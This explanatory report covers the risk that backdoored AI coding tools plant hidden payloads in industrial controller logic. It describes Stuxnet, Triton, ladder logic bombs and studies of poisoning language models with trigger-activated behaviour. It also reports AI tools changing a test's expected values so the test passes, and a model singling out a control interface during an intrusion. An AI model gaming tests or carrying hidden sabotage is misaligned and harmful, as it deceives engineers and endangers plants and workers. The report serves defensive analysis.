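# Hidden Payloads in AI-Generated Code for Industrial Control Systems

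## Industrial controllers and the AI tools that write their programs

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks and devices that monitor and control a physical process, such as pumping drinking water or welding car bodies. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), meaning hardware and software that senses or changes the physical world, as opposed to office IT. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the controlling. They are rugged computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set outputs such as valves and motors. Engineers write that program, called the control logic, for each plant or machine, and large language models now write some of it for them. Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and several other vendors offer tools that turn plain-language requests into controller code.

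These tools also give attackers a new way into a plant. A hidden payload is logic that someone deliberately places in a program to cause harm and disguises as part of the program's normal function. An attacker who can tamper with the model behind a coding tool, or with the software around that model, might get a hidden payload into a plant without having access to the plant, because the engineer would install it. Whether this would work depends on how controllers run their programs and on what happens to a program between the engineer's request and its installation on the controller.

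### How a controller runs its program

The basic unit of industrial control is a loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point), and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, responds to the difference. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

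A PLC closes the control loop by repeating a scan cycle. It copies the state of its inputs into memory, then runs the whole control program on that copy, so a sensor reading that changes partway through cannot make one part of the program contradict another. It then writes the results to its outputs, does some housekeeping and starts again. A scan of ten milliseconds is ordinary, and at that rate the program runs 8.64 million times a day. An input change that just misses one reading has to wait for the next, so the slowest response takes roughly two scans. If a scan runs too long, a watchdog timer stops the program.

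Because of the watchdog, control logic cannot simply pause until something happens. It has to finish within milliseconds, every time, and remember where it was. Take a pump that fills a tank:

```
IF Level < 40.0 THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
ELSIF Level > 60.0 THEN
    Pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The pump starts when the level falls below 40 per cent and stops when it rises above 60 per cent. In between, `Pump` keeps the value it had in the previous scan. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, keeps the motor from switching on and off every few seconds. It also means that the level alone does not determine what the pump is doing. At 50 per cent, the pump may be running or idle, depending on what came before. Real programs are much larger. *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, a white paper from CODESYS, a German company whose programming software serves many makes of controller, reports that they now routinely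 contain thousands of variables. Someone who watches such a machine for an afternoon therefore learns rather little about what it will do next month.

The five lines above are in Structured Text, one of the languages of IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC programming. The current edition, IEC (2025), also includes two graphical languages: ladder diagram, which resembles the relay wiring that PLCs replaced, and function block diagram, in which the engineer joins boxes with lines. Another notation, sequential function chart, organises a program into steps. The previous edition, IEC (2013), also included a second text language, Instruction List, which is no longer in the abstract of the current edition. Language models work in text, and Structured Text is the PLC language they most often write. Siemens calls its version SCL.

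A PLC is usually connected to an engineering workstation and operator screens. Engineers use the workstation to write and compile control logic and to send the finished program to the PLC. Operators use the screens, called human-machine interfaces (HMIs), to watch the process and change set points. The values on the screens usually come from the PLC, so an operator checking a tank, for example, sees the level the PLC reports, which may differ from the actual level. NIST asks plants to prepare for incidents in which false information sent to operators disguises an unauthorised change.

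Where a process could injure people or wreck equipment, there may also be a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. For the tank, a second level sensor with its own logic might cut power to the pump at 95 per cent, whatever the PLC commands. NIST describes these systems as often independent of the ordinary controls and, historically, physically cut off from them. Some modern designs communicate with the control system or share a device with it. CAD NEWS's *Kontinuierlicher Zugriff auf neue Software*, for instance, describes a Siemens controller that can run motion control and safety programs independently of each other on a multicore processor.

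### From a request to a running machine

Siemens released its Eigen Engineering Agent on 20 April 2026. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task and check the result, as well as answer questions. Eigen works with TIA Portal, the software engineers use to configure and program Siemens controllers. TIA Portal has more than 600,000 users, according to RTTNews' *Siemens Unveils Autonomous AI Engineering Agent* (2026). A predecessor to Eigen, Engineering Copilot TIA, was still in beta with pilot customers when Siemens demonstrated it at the SPS trade fair in 2025, according to Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks*.

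More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in Eigen's pilot. Siemens claims in its launch release that the agent works at two to five times the speed of manual work, with up to 80 per cent higher "solution quality" and 50 per cent greater engineering efficiency, but the release does not explain how the company measured quality. JC's *Siemens lança no Brasil o Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) reports that at the Brazilian launch in October the company's figures came with the caveat that gains vary with the context of use. The size of the pilot shows that industry is interested, but not how much generated logic is running in plants.

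An engineer who wants the tank control from the example above could make nearly the same request as the one in CODESYS's white paper, which asks for a function block (a reusable piece of logic with its own memory) for two-point control with hysteresis, plus a call to it from the main program. Engineers can also upload specifications and coding standards to Eigen, according to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an automation engineer's account of the tool. In June 2026, Siemens announced in *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* that the agent could read electrical design files and could build a complete project within minutes from a plain-language description of a machine's stations, devices and behaviour. The model's input can therefore include much that the engineer did not write and may not have read closely.

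Before generating code, the agent reads the project the code has to fit, including its function blocks, data types, operator screens and drive settings, according to Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). The service runs in Siemens's cloud. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a Siemens presentation on the agent's predecessor, shows the general arrangement. The request goes to an orchestrator, a program that divides the work between more than one language model and a store of searchable reference material. In the presentation, Siemens promises not to keep customers' input. The diagram labels the models only "XY" and "YZ", so a customer relying on it could not tell which model was writing the code.

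The next step is compilation, which translates the source text into something the controller can execute. CODESYS describes this stage in the most detail. The model writes the function block into the open project, runs the compiler, receives error messages with line numbers, and corrects the code until it compiles. The same loop can include static analysis, which checks the code against more than 100 configurable rules without running it. Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* says that Eigen similarly fixes compile errors, checks code against a style guide and generates test logic. But a compiler does not check whether a value suits the tank, so the example program would also compile with 96 in place of 60.

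Siemens adds a further check, which it presents as the difference between Eigen and a general chatbot. The agent compares its output with the project's requirements and revises it before the engineer sees anything. This is surely useful for catching ordinary mistakes, but it is weak protection against a tampered model, because that same model helps check the output. Even models that haven't been tampered with can be unreliable at checking their own work. CODESYS warns that AI tools tend to change a test's expected values to make the test pass, leaving the underlying fault in place.

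Siemens acknowledges that engineers now review generated code where they used to write programs from scratch. Antomatix also reports Siemens's caveat that it cannot guarantee the code is fully correct, in syntax or in meaning, and that engineers must check it. CODESYS, despite its commercial interest in the technology, writes that the complexity of AI-generated changes regularly exceeds what human review alone can reliably validate, and it treats extensive testing as a precondition for using its tool. Careful review also takes as long as it did before, even though Siemens reports that Prism Systems, an American pilot customer, cut the work of creating, modifying and importing SCL code to seconds.

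Engineers test the program in simulation before it controls real equipment. At the Hannover Messe trade fair in April, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated a digital twin, a software model of the factory on which engineers can test a complete controller project before they deploy hardware. Schneider Electric (2026) describes a similar workflow in which specialised agents validate the logic before deployment. Simulation can expose behavioural errors that a compiler cannot, but only under the conditions that someone chose to simulate. Formal verification aims to cover the remaining conditions by proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property for every input in the model being checked.

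In the last step, the download, the engineering workstation sends the compiled program to the PLC. Many controllers have a physical key switch to control this step, and NIST advises leaving the key in the "Run" position unless someone is actively programming the device. This is a good defence against an outsider who tries to replace the program over the network, but it doesn't stop a bad program that arrives during an authorised download, when the engineer has turned the key on purpose. The program may then stay in place for a long time. According to NIST, OT equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

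### Whose model, and where it runs

Siemens provides the model for Eigen, but other vendors increasingly let customers choose their own. CODESYS released its Development System MCP Server on 28 April 2026, eight days after Siemens released Eigen. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software, to give a model direct access to the live project. CODESYS has validated the server with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and it also works with other compatible models. For firms that will not send their designs to a cloud service, CODESYS is working with Intel on models that run locally. The two companies make these by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case PLC code.

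Rockwell, a large American maker of controllers, also has a copilot in its cloud-based design software. The copilot writes routines in ladder diagram or Structured Text and assigns programs to controllers, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*. On 21 October, Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, which coordinates AI agents across its design, simulation and testing software and goes on sale in the first quarter of 2027. Customers will be able to use models that Rockwell hosts or connect their own, including open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) running on their own machines. In a demonstration announced on 3 December, Rockwell Automation (2026) had an agent write PLC code entirely offline, using an open NVIDIA model that Rockwell had fine-tuned.

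Schneider's industrial copilot runs on Microsoft's Azure AI service. It automates tasks that include writing control logic, according to Marine Link's *Schneider Electric, Microsoft Collaborate on Autonomous Production* (2026), and Schneider says that engineering teams report time savings of up to 50 per cent. In November, Schneider Electric (2026) announced a release of its automation platform that also makes it easier to connect outside AI tools. Beckhoff, a German competitor, has an assistant that suggests PLC code from plain-language descriptions. Even Siemens is becoming a little more open, since the November version of TIA Portal lets engineers store the hardware configuration as text that AI systems can process, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*.

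Vendors mostly present local models as the secure option. A model that never connects to the internet cannot leak a factory's designs over it, but it keeps whatever it learned in training, including any tendency to insert hidden payloads. Rockwell's demonstration also included OpenShell, software that isolates an agent and controls which files, networks and credentials it can reach. OpenShell enforces these limits from outside the agent, so the agent cannot switch them off. This is good protection against an agent that strays beyond its task, but it does not stop an agent from writing a payload into control logic, because the agent has permission to write that logic.

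The products also differ in how much they leave to the user. CODESYS says that its tool cannot yet run long tasks without human confirmation at each step, although changes to the project take effect immediately and the software offers only limited ways to undo them. The company plans to add support for ladder diagram, tools for monitoring and debugging running controllers, and a fully agentic mode in which the engineer reviews the finished result. Rockwell is stricter about safety-related code, which its Design Studio copilot can explain but cannot modify. A payload that came through that copilot would therefore have to leave the safety logic unchanged, which matters a great deal in a plant where that logic is sound and independent.

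### Payloads, triggers and backdoors

Commissioning would probably expose a payload that did its damage on the first scan, so an attacker has reason to add a trigger, a condition that activates the hidden behaviour. The term applies to both payloads and AI models. A payload's trigger is a condition in the running plant, such as a particular state of the process, while a model's trigger is something in its input, which includes the request and any project files and documents that come with it.

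The second kind belongs to a model backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when its trigger is present. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can write good code, so a customer who tries it for a month may see nothing wrong. One way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to teach the model a behaviour. The poisoned examples could enter during the original training or later fine-tuning.

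A backdoor in a model and a payload in the code can each exist without the other. A backdoored model acts when it writes the code, perhaps only once, on an engineering workstation or in a data centre. The payload takes effect later, in the plant, when the model may no longer be connected to anything. An attacker who controls another part of the coding tool can insert a payload even if the model has no backdoor. A backdoored model might also write code whose fault has no trigger of its own and is present from the first scan. The distinction matters in practice because finding a backdoor requires examining the model rather than the program, where a payload would be found.

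### Accidents, intruders and trusted tools

People often discuss hidden payloads together with two other problems that involve AI and industrial code. The most common is surely the accidental flaw. In internal trials, CODESYS found several that recur in AI-generated Structured Text. Models copied the same control logic into several programs, where the copies become inconsistent as engineers edit them, and scattered initial values around the project. They hard-coded settings where the engineers who commission the machine wouldn't see them. They also guessed at how library blocks worked and gave them the wrong parameters, which still compiles if the data types match. Any of these flaws could cause trouble in a plant, but they are unintentional. They aren't designed to escape testing or to trigger at a damaging moment, and a team that knows the usual patterns can write rules to catch them.

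Malware that an intruder writes with AI is a different problem, and it can affect a plant whose own engineers don't use AI. The intruder still has to get into the network, reach a controller or an engineering workstation, and change something without permission. Attackers do target this equipment, as a 2026 campaign against Siemens controllers showed, and language models may speed up their work. The familiar defences still apply: separate networks, strict control of remote access, and the controller's key switch set to "Run".

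An attacker can deliver a payload through a developer's own trusted tool without breaking into the plant, by tampering with the model, its training data or the software around it, possibly long before and at another company. An authorised engineer then asks a licensed product for a piece of control logic, approves the result and downloads it with valid credentials. Access controls don't stop this because every step is authorised, so defence depends on checks of the code itself and on whatever protects the process if those checks fail. However, the attacker has less control than someone who breaks in. Someone who has never seen the plant must get harmful logic into a project with its own equipment and layout, and that logic must survive compilation, review and testing by people who know the process better.

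Those people may not recognise an attack even when they find one. A library block with a wrong parameter looks the same whether the model made a mistake or someone trained it to produce that value. They would naturally correct the number and keep using the same tool to write the rest of the program.

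## How hidden logic in a controller can cause physical damage

A hidden payload in a controller can cause physical damage only if the controller runs it and its trigger condition occurs in the plant. An output, or a value on the operators' screens, must then be wrong for long enough to cause damage. The operators must fail to notice in time, and any protection that works independently of the controller must fail to intervene. A defender can prevent the damage by blocking any one of these steps.

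### From a line of code to broken equipment

In the tank example, the pump should stop at 60 per cent. In a larger program, much of the logic sits in branches that run only in some modes, such as cleaning or manual operation, or in blocks that no other part of the program calls. A payload in an uncalled block has no effect. If the payload is in the main pump logic and the controller scans every ten milliseconds, it checks its trigger condition 100 times a second.

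Choosing that condition is difficult. A common condition will probably occur during commissioning, when engineers are watching closely and can still fix the program cheaply. A very rare one may never occur. The attacker wants a state that the plant reaches in ordinary service but did not reach in testing, and may have to choose it without having observed the plant in either.

The output then has to stay wrong long enough to cause damage. If the payload kept the pump running past 60 per cent for a single ten-millisecond scan, nothing would happen, because the motor takes far longer than that to respond and the water takes longer still to rise. The time before damage occurs depends on the machine. A large tank might take an hour to overflow, whereas a press can close on a misplaced part in under a second.

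During that hour, an operator may see the level pass 60 per cent and stop the pump. But if the payload also falsifies the level the PLC reports, the operator sees a normal reading. Someone walking past might still hear the pump or read a gauge on the tank wall. At the press, nobody has time to react, so false readings would only make the cause harder to find afterwards.

The last obstacle is protection that does not depend on the PLC. If the tank has the separate cut-off at 95 per cent, the plant loses some production instead of flooding a room. An overflow pipe gives similar protection without any logic. But engineers design these protections for dangerous extremes, so they would not stop a pump from starting and stopping so often that it wears out years early.

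Hidden logic can push equipment past a limit, or wear it out while every reading stays within the permitted range. It can also stop the process or spoil the product without breaking anything. If it disables a protection, it may do no harm until something else goes wrong, such as an ordinary fault. A disabled protection is hard to discover in operation because the plant runs normally without the protection.

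### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on industrial controllers, relied on slow wear and false readings. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of gas centrifuges spun at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) showed that Stuxnet contained two payloads, which attacked the centrifuges' fragile rotors in different ways.

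The earlier payload raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It ran on the Siemens controllers of the Cascade Protection System, which isolated failing centrifuges and vented excess gas. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant could not have kept running without this system. The payload intercepted the signals between the legitimate program and the plant and passed them on unchanged until a rare combination of process conditions occurred. It then replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop, so the legitimate program and the control room both received normal values. Meanwhile, it closed valves to trap gas in the centrifuges and, Langner believes, falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the vents stayed shut.

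The payload also monitored the centrifuges closely, apparently so it could stop before they failed in large numbers. Langner infers that the attackers wanted rotors to break early and look unreliable. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack.

The later payload, from 2009, was much simpler. It ran on smaller Siemens controllers that set the rotor speeds, and about once a month it suspended the legitimate program. One attack commanded a speed of 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. The next took 50 minutes to slow the rotors almost to a standstill and bring them back up, which carried them through speeds at which they vibrate. While the legitimate program was suspended, nothing updated the speed in the controller's memory. A screen that read that memory would have kept showing the last normal value, so this payload did not need to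 replay any readings. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used reports from international nuclear inspectors to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak. The timing is consistent with Stuxnet, and the top speed in its code is close to the most that the aluminium rotors could withstand. But up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges failed in a normal year, and a badly made batch could have added to the losses. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor power supplies that Stuxnet targeted. The plant's output of enriched uranium even rose over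 the same months, although it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

Independent safety systems may have limited the damage. Albright and colleagues note that the plant had systems to empty the centrifuges of gas after a malfunction, and that analysts at the security company Symantec found nothing in Stuxnet to block them. Langner thinks the attackers held back deliberately, because the later payload left the Cascade Protection System alone even though a small piece of existing code could have disabled it. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years, but acknowledges that no outsider knows how many controllers carried the payload. Stuxnet probably did break centrifuges, but the figure of 1,000 is inferred from centrifuge replacements.

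The attack required detailed knowledge of one plant. Its creators had to know how the centrifuges were grouped, which controllers ran them, how the pressure sensors were numbered and how much stress the rotors could withstand. Langner argues that they must also have tested the attack on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty ones respond differently. Some of this knowledge went out of date when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the pressure attack useless.

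### Triton

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to target the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). This system, the plant's last line of protection, used Triconex safety controllers from Schneider Electric. Triton altered the controllers' firmware in memory, a layer below the control logic, so an engineer reading the safety program would not have seen the change.

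The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to stop working while appearing normal. That alone would not have damaged the plant. Damage would have required another fault or attack to push the process past a limit, with nothing left to shut it down.

Triton had to match the controller it targeted more than the industrial process. The FBI describes it as built for one controller model and a small range of firmware versions. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some of the controllers accepted new code only when a physical key was turned to "program", and that the attackers found at least some keys already in that position. One such controller was connected to equipment for sulphur recovery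 and burner management.

The attack failed because of bugs in the malware. The safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. The Department of Justice reports two automatic emergency shutdowns in total, and an investigation then uncovered the malware. Neither agency reports broken equipment or injuries. The FBI reports that the attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, and prosecutors allege that in 2018 they tried to hack a US company that ran similar refineries.

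The Triton attack suggests that unfamiliar industrial equipment is hard to tamper with, even for a well-resourced group that already has access to it. An attacker using a compromised coding tool would avoid some of that difficulty. The payload would be ordinary control logic that the vendor's compiler had checked against the real project, so it would be less likely to crash the controller and expose the attack.

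### Ladder logic bombs

In *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017) treated Stuxnet as one example of a wider class of attack. They defined a ladder logic bomb as malware written in ladder diagram or another IEC 61131-3 language that an attacker inserts into a controller's existing program. It either changes the program's behaviour permanently or waits for a trigger. A hidden payload from an AI coding tool would be very similar except in its delivery, since Govil and colleagues assumed an outsider who reaches the PLC at least once, over the network or in person.

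Govil and colleagues first tried to replace the firmware on a Rockwell controller, but it rejected their version because it lacked the manufacturer's digital signature. The controller required no signature for control logic and accepted a new program without checking who had sent it. A physical switch could block remote changes, but they observed that plants often leave it in the programming position for convenience. The Triton attackers found a switch left in much the same way.

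The logic bombs built for the paper could stop the controller, falsify sensor readings or secretly record data. Possible triggers included a particular input, a sequence of inputs, a timer and an internal state of the program, such as a fault code. According to the paper, using an internal state as the trigger requires complete knowledge of the control logic. A timer requires almost none, so an attacker who has never seen the plant could use one.

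Govil and colleagues tested the bombs at a small working water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Each bomb increased the program's memory use by only 2.6 to 4.1 per cent. They then ran a contest in which six teams from universities and industry worked remotely on a real PLC to find three planted problems. One team got its answer by an unrelated route, so its result was excluded. Of the other five, one found all three problems, one found a single problem and three found none.

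This is weak evidence about how experienced plant engineers would do, because not all of the contestants knew ladder logic well and their only information about the plant came from a manual. It does show that people can miss a short piece of harmful logic even when they know there is something to find, and a reviewer of AI-generated code usually doesn't know that. Software may do better. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, 2026) reports a verification tool that found all 30 bombs in a test collection.

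As a countermeasure, Govil and colleagues proposed keeping an approved copy of every program and regularly comparing it with what the controllers are running. This would detect changes an intruder made to the logic after approval, but not a payload from a coding tool, because the approved copy would already contain it.

### Does the attacker need to know the plant?

Someone who tampers with a coding model may know nothing about the plants where its code will run, and a sceptic can reasonably argue that this rules out serious damage. *PCaaD* (Green, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) calls the missing knowledge "process comprehension", an understanding of the characteristics and components that keep a system delivering its service safely. It reports a consensus among researchers and practitioners that an attacker cannot practically acquire this understanding from a PLC alone without being noticed.

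Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues accept in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) that preparing an attack is much harder than carrying it out. A plant can have hundreds of sensors, set points and actuators, and it is hard to tell which of them matter. All nine earlier studies they compared used more than one source of information about the target.

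Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues tested how little an attacker needs to disrupt a plant. Their imagined attacker has only an abstract diagram of the plant, which is enough to work out which sensors and set points influence which control functions. The attacker has no simulator, doesn't know the operating values and gets one attempt, in which they can falsify a single sensor. The researchers used known patterns of software weakness to pick promising sensors, then checked their choices on the Tennessee Eastman Plant, a simulated chemical process often used in research. In 748 simulations covering 2.52 years of simulated operation, the chosen sensors tended to be those whose manipulation shut the plant down fastest. The results were comparable to those of earlier work that relied on detailed plant information.

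However, causing a shutdown is much easier than causing damage. A shutdown can be very expensive, but safety systems also shut equipment down to prevent explosions. The experiment therefore weakens the sceptic's argument about disruption but leaves the argument about broken equipment mostly intact.

Plants are also more alike than Natanz might suggest. Vendors supply libraries of ready-made blocks for common tasks, and Green and colleagues point out that these blocks are identical wherever engineers use them, so an attacker who has studied one can recognise it elsewhere. Langner similarly argues that an engineer who knows the control system of one power station can apply most of that knowledge at another that uses the same product, and that an attacker who doesn't mind frequent failures can try many sites at once.

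Some attacks require almost no knowledge of the process. According to Green and colleagues, Industroyer, the malware that the FBI blames for a 2016 blackout in Ukraine, set every variable it could find on its target devices to zero. That was enough to cut off power, although a blackout, like a shutdown, does not necessarily damage equipment.

A tampered model can obtain details of the plant even if the attacker never does. According to Siemens, its agent reads the existing project before writing code and can add devices to the project from electrical design files. Such a project contains much more than the information Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues gave their attacker, which was which sensors feed which control functions. A tampered model would have all of this while writing the code, so nobody would need to send anything back to the attacker.

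A controller project describes how the plant should behave, but it may not include how much pressure a vessel can take, at what pressure the relief valves open or how worn a bearing is. The independent protections may be in a separate project, or not in software at all. Langner likewise argues that the knowledge behind Stuxnet, the attack on Natanz, could not have come from network traffic and computer configurations alone. A capable model could fill some gaps from general engineering knowledge, such as the fact that many pumps overheat if they run dry, but its assumptions about the particular machine would still be guesses.

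Testing the payload is the larger problem for an attacker. Stuxnet's creators apparently had working centrifuges to practise on, and Triton's had access to the real plant's network and still made mistakes. An attacker working through a model has neither, so they must train the model in advance to judge correctly projects that nobody has seen, and they may never learn whether the payload worked.

The sceptic is therefore probably right that precise, well-disguised damage to a chosen plant would take close to Stuxnet's resources, even with a tampered model. The argument is much weaker if the attacker would be satisfied with stoppages, or with occasional damage at any plants that use the tool and lack good independent protection.

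### What attackers have done with AI so far

Intruders already use AI models to explore industrial systems. In January 2026, an intruder broke into a Mexican water utility with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The industrial security company Dragos helped to investigate the case and described it in *AI in the Breach*. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), Claude identified an interface to the industrial equipment as a valuable target without being asked to look for one. Attempts to guess the interface's password failed. The episode gives some support to the idea that a general model can recognise what matters in an unfamiliar plant, although identifying a control interface requires far less knowledge than damaging a pump.

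In August, the joint US advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) disclosed a larger campaign. Intruders were using internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens controllers, then running AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts could read and write the controllers' memory, configuration data and ladder logic. The targets included Siemens's safety controllers, and manufacturing, energy and water were among the most targeted sectors.

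The agencies judge that the intruders were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. They warn of possible equipment damage and safety incidents but do not report any from this campaign. They also do not describe a poisoned coding tool. The intruders had to reach each controller themselves, so the advisory's main remedies are defences against outsiders, such as taking PLCs off the internet and installing security patches.

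The advisory followed reports of attacks on water systems in several US states by suspected Iranian state-backed hackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the attackers changed the network addresses of exposed PLCs and set passwords on them, which shut down some equipment and left several utilities unable to view their systems. The attackers did not need to know how the water systems worked to do this.

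In 2026, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one PLC model to another. The work took extensive human help, and the final stage alone cost $535.74 in model fees. The adapted attack worked, but an attempt to extend it permanently disabled the controller.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a tampered model delivering a damaging payload to a plant. The nearest precedent involves ordinary software delivered by a similarly trusted route. US prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2014, Russian intelligence officers hid malware called Havex in legitimate updates from makers of industrial control software, and that customers installed it. The attackers used Havex to open backdoors and look for more industrial devices, but the prosecutors do not allege that it damaged any.

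The lack of cases is only modest evidence that plants are safe from this kind of attack. Siemens and CODESYS released their current agent tools in April 2026, so there has been little time for an attack to develop or be discovered. Malicious control code can also go unrecognised for years. Someone uploaded a copy of Stuxnet's first payload to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and the antivirus industry took six years to identify it as malware.

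## How a code-writing model acquires a hidden behaviour

An attacker can get a payload into a controller by altering the model that will write the controller's program. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine the text it produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection gathered mostly from the web. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then turns it into an assistant or a coding agent using far fewer, more carefully chosen examples. A developer may also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights for a special task. The finished weights then go to whoever will run them, often through a public website. An attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these points.

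*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. Data poisoning needs much less access, but the attacker cannot test the model before the victim releases it. Someone who poisons a model directly can keep adjusting it until it reliably writes the payload.

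### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A customer who tries out a coding model usually measures how often it gets things wrong. If a share p of the test requests contain the trigger, the result is a weighted average:

overall error = (1 − p) × error on ordinary requests + p × error on triggered requests

If the model fails on 10 per cent of ordinary requests and on every triggered one, and 1 request in 10,000 contains the trigger, its overall error rate is 10.009 per cent instead of 10 per cent. A test of 500 programming tasks is far too small to detect the difference, and there is about a 95 per cent chance that none of the tasks contains the trigger.

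The attacker has to keep the model's error on ordinary requests low, because a buyer who has a clean version to compare it with may notice if planting the backdoor has made the model worse.

A rare trigger also helps the backdoor survive later training. Clean training examples do not contain the trigger, so they never directly correct what the model does when the trigger appears. They can still weaken the backdoor, because the same weights produce both the ordinary and the hidden behaviour.

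### Pre-training data

An attacker can poison pre-training data just by publishing text where a developer's web crawler will collect it. The collection is too large for the developer's data team to read, so they rely on automatic filters to catch poisoned text. It is harder for the attacker to work out how much text is needed.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that, for at least one simple backdoor, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. The study was by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

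Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and ran every combination three times.

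The researchers then gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the phrase, and measured how unpredictable its output was. On their scale, a rise of more than 50 means visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the 600-million-parameter model. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them.

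The number of documents needed was nearly, but not exactly, constant across model sizes. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and less strongly than the others, but with 500 the results for all four sizes largely overlapped. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

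The gibberish study does not show that 250 web pages could make a model sabotage a pump. Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to teach, and any user would notice it, whereas a hidden payload has to be working code that suits the request. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The study also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training.

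An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the posts to avoid harming real sites. Of 181,857 pages in a public web archive, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. The software that extracts text from pages kept 72 per cent of the simulated comments, and the filters that remove poor text let through about 5.5 per cent of those. Multiplying these rates gives a comment about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data.

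At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages. The attacker could automate the comments, but website moderators would have many chances to spot a campaign of that size. The estimate also comes from one openly published filtering process, and the large AI companies may filter differently.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, then tested whether a backdoor planted this early could reach a finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text that was 0.1 per cent poison. They post-trained the models on clean data to make agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

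The hidden behaviour persisted in the agents. In the most successful version of the attack, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own request would supply. Given 32 attempts at each triggered prompt, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts, and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. Without the trigger, the command almost never appeared. Standard tests after pre-training did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

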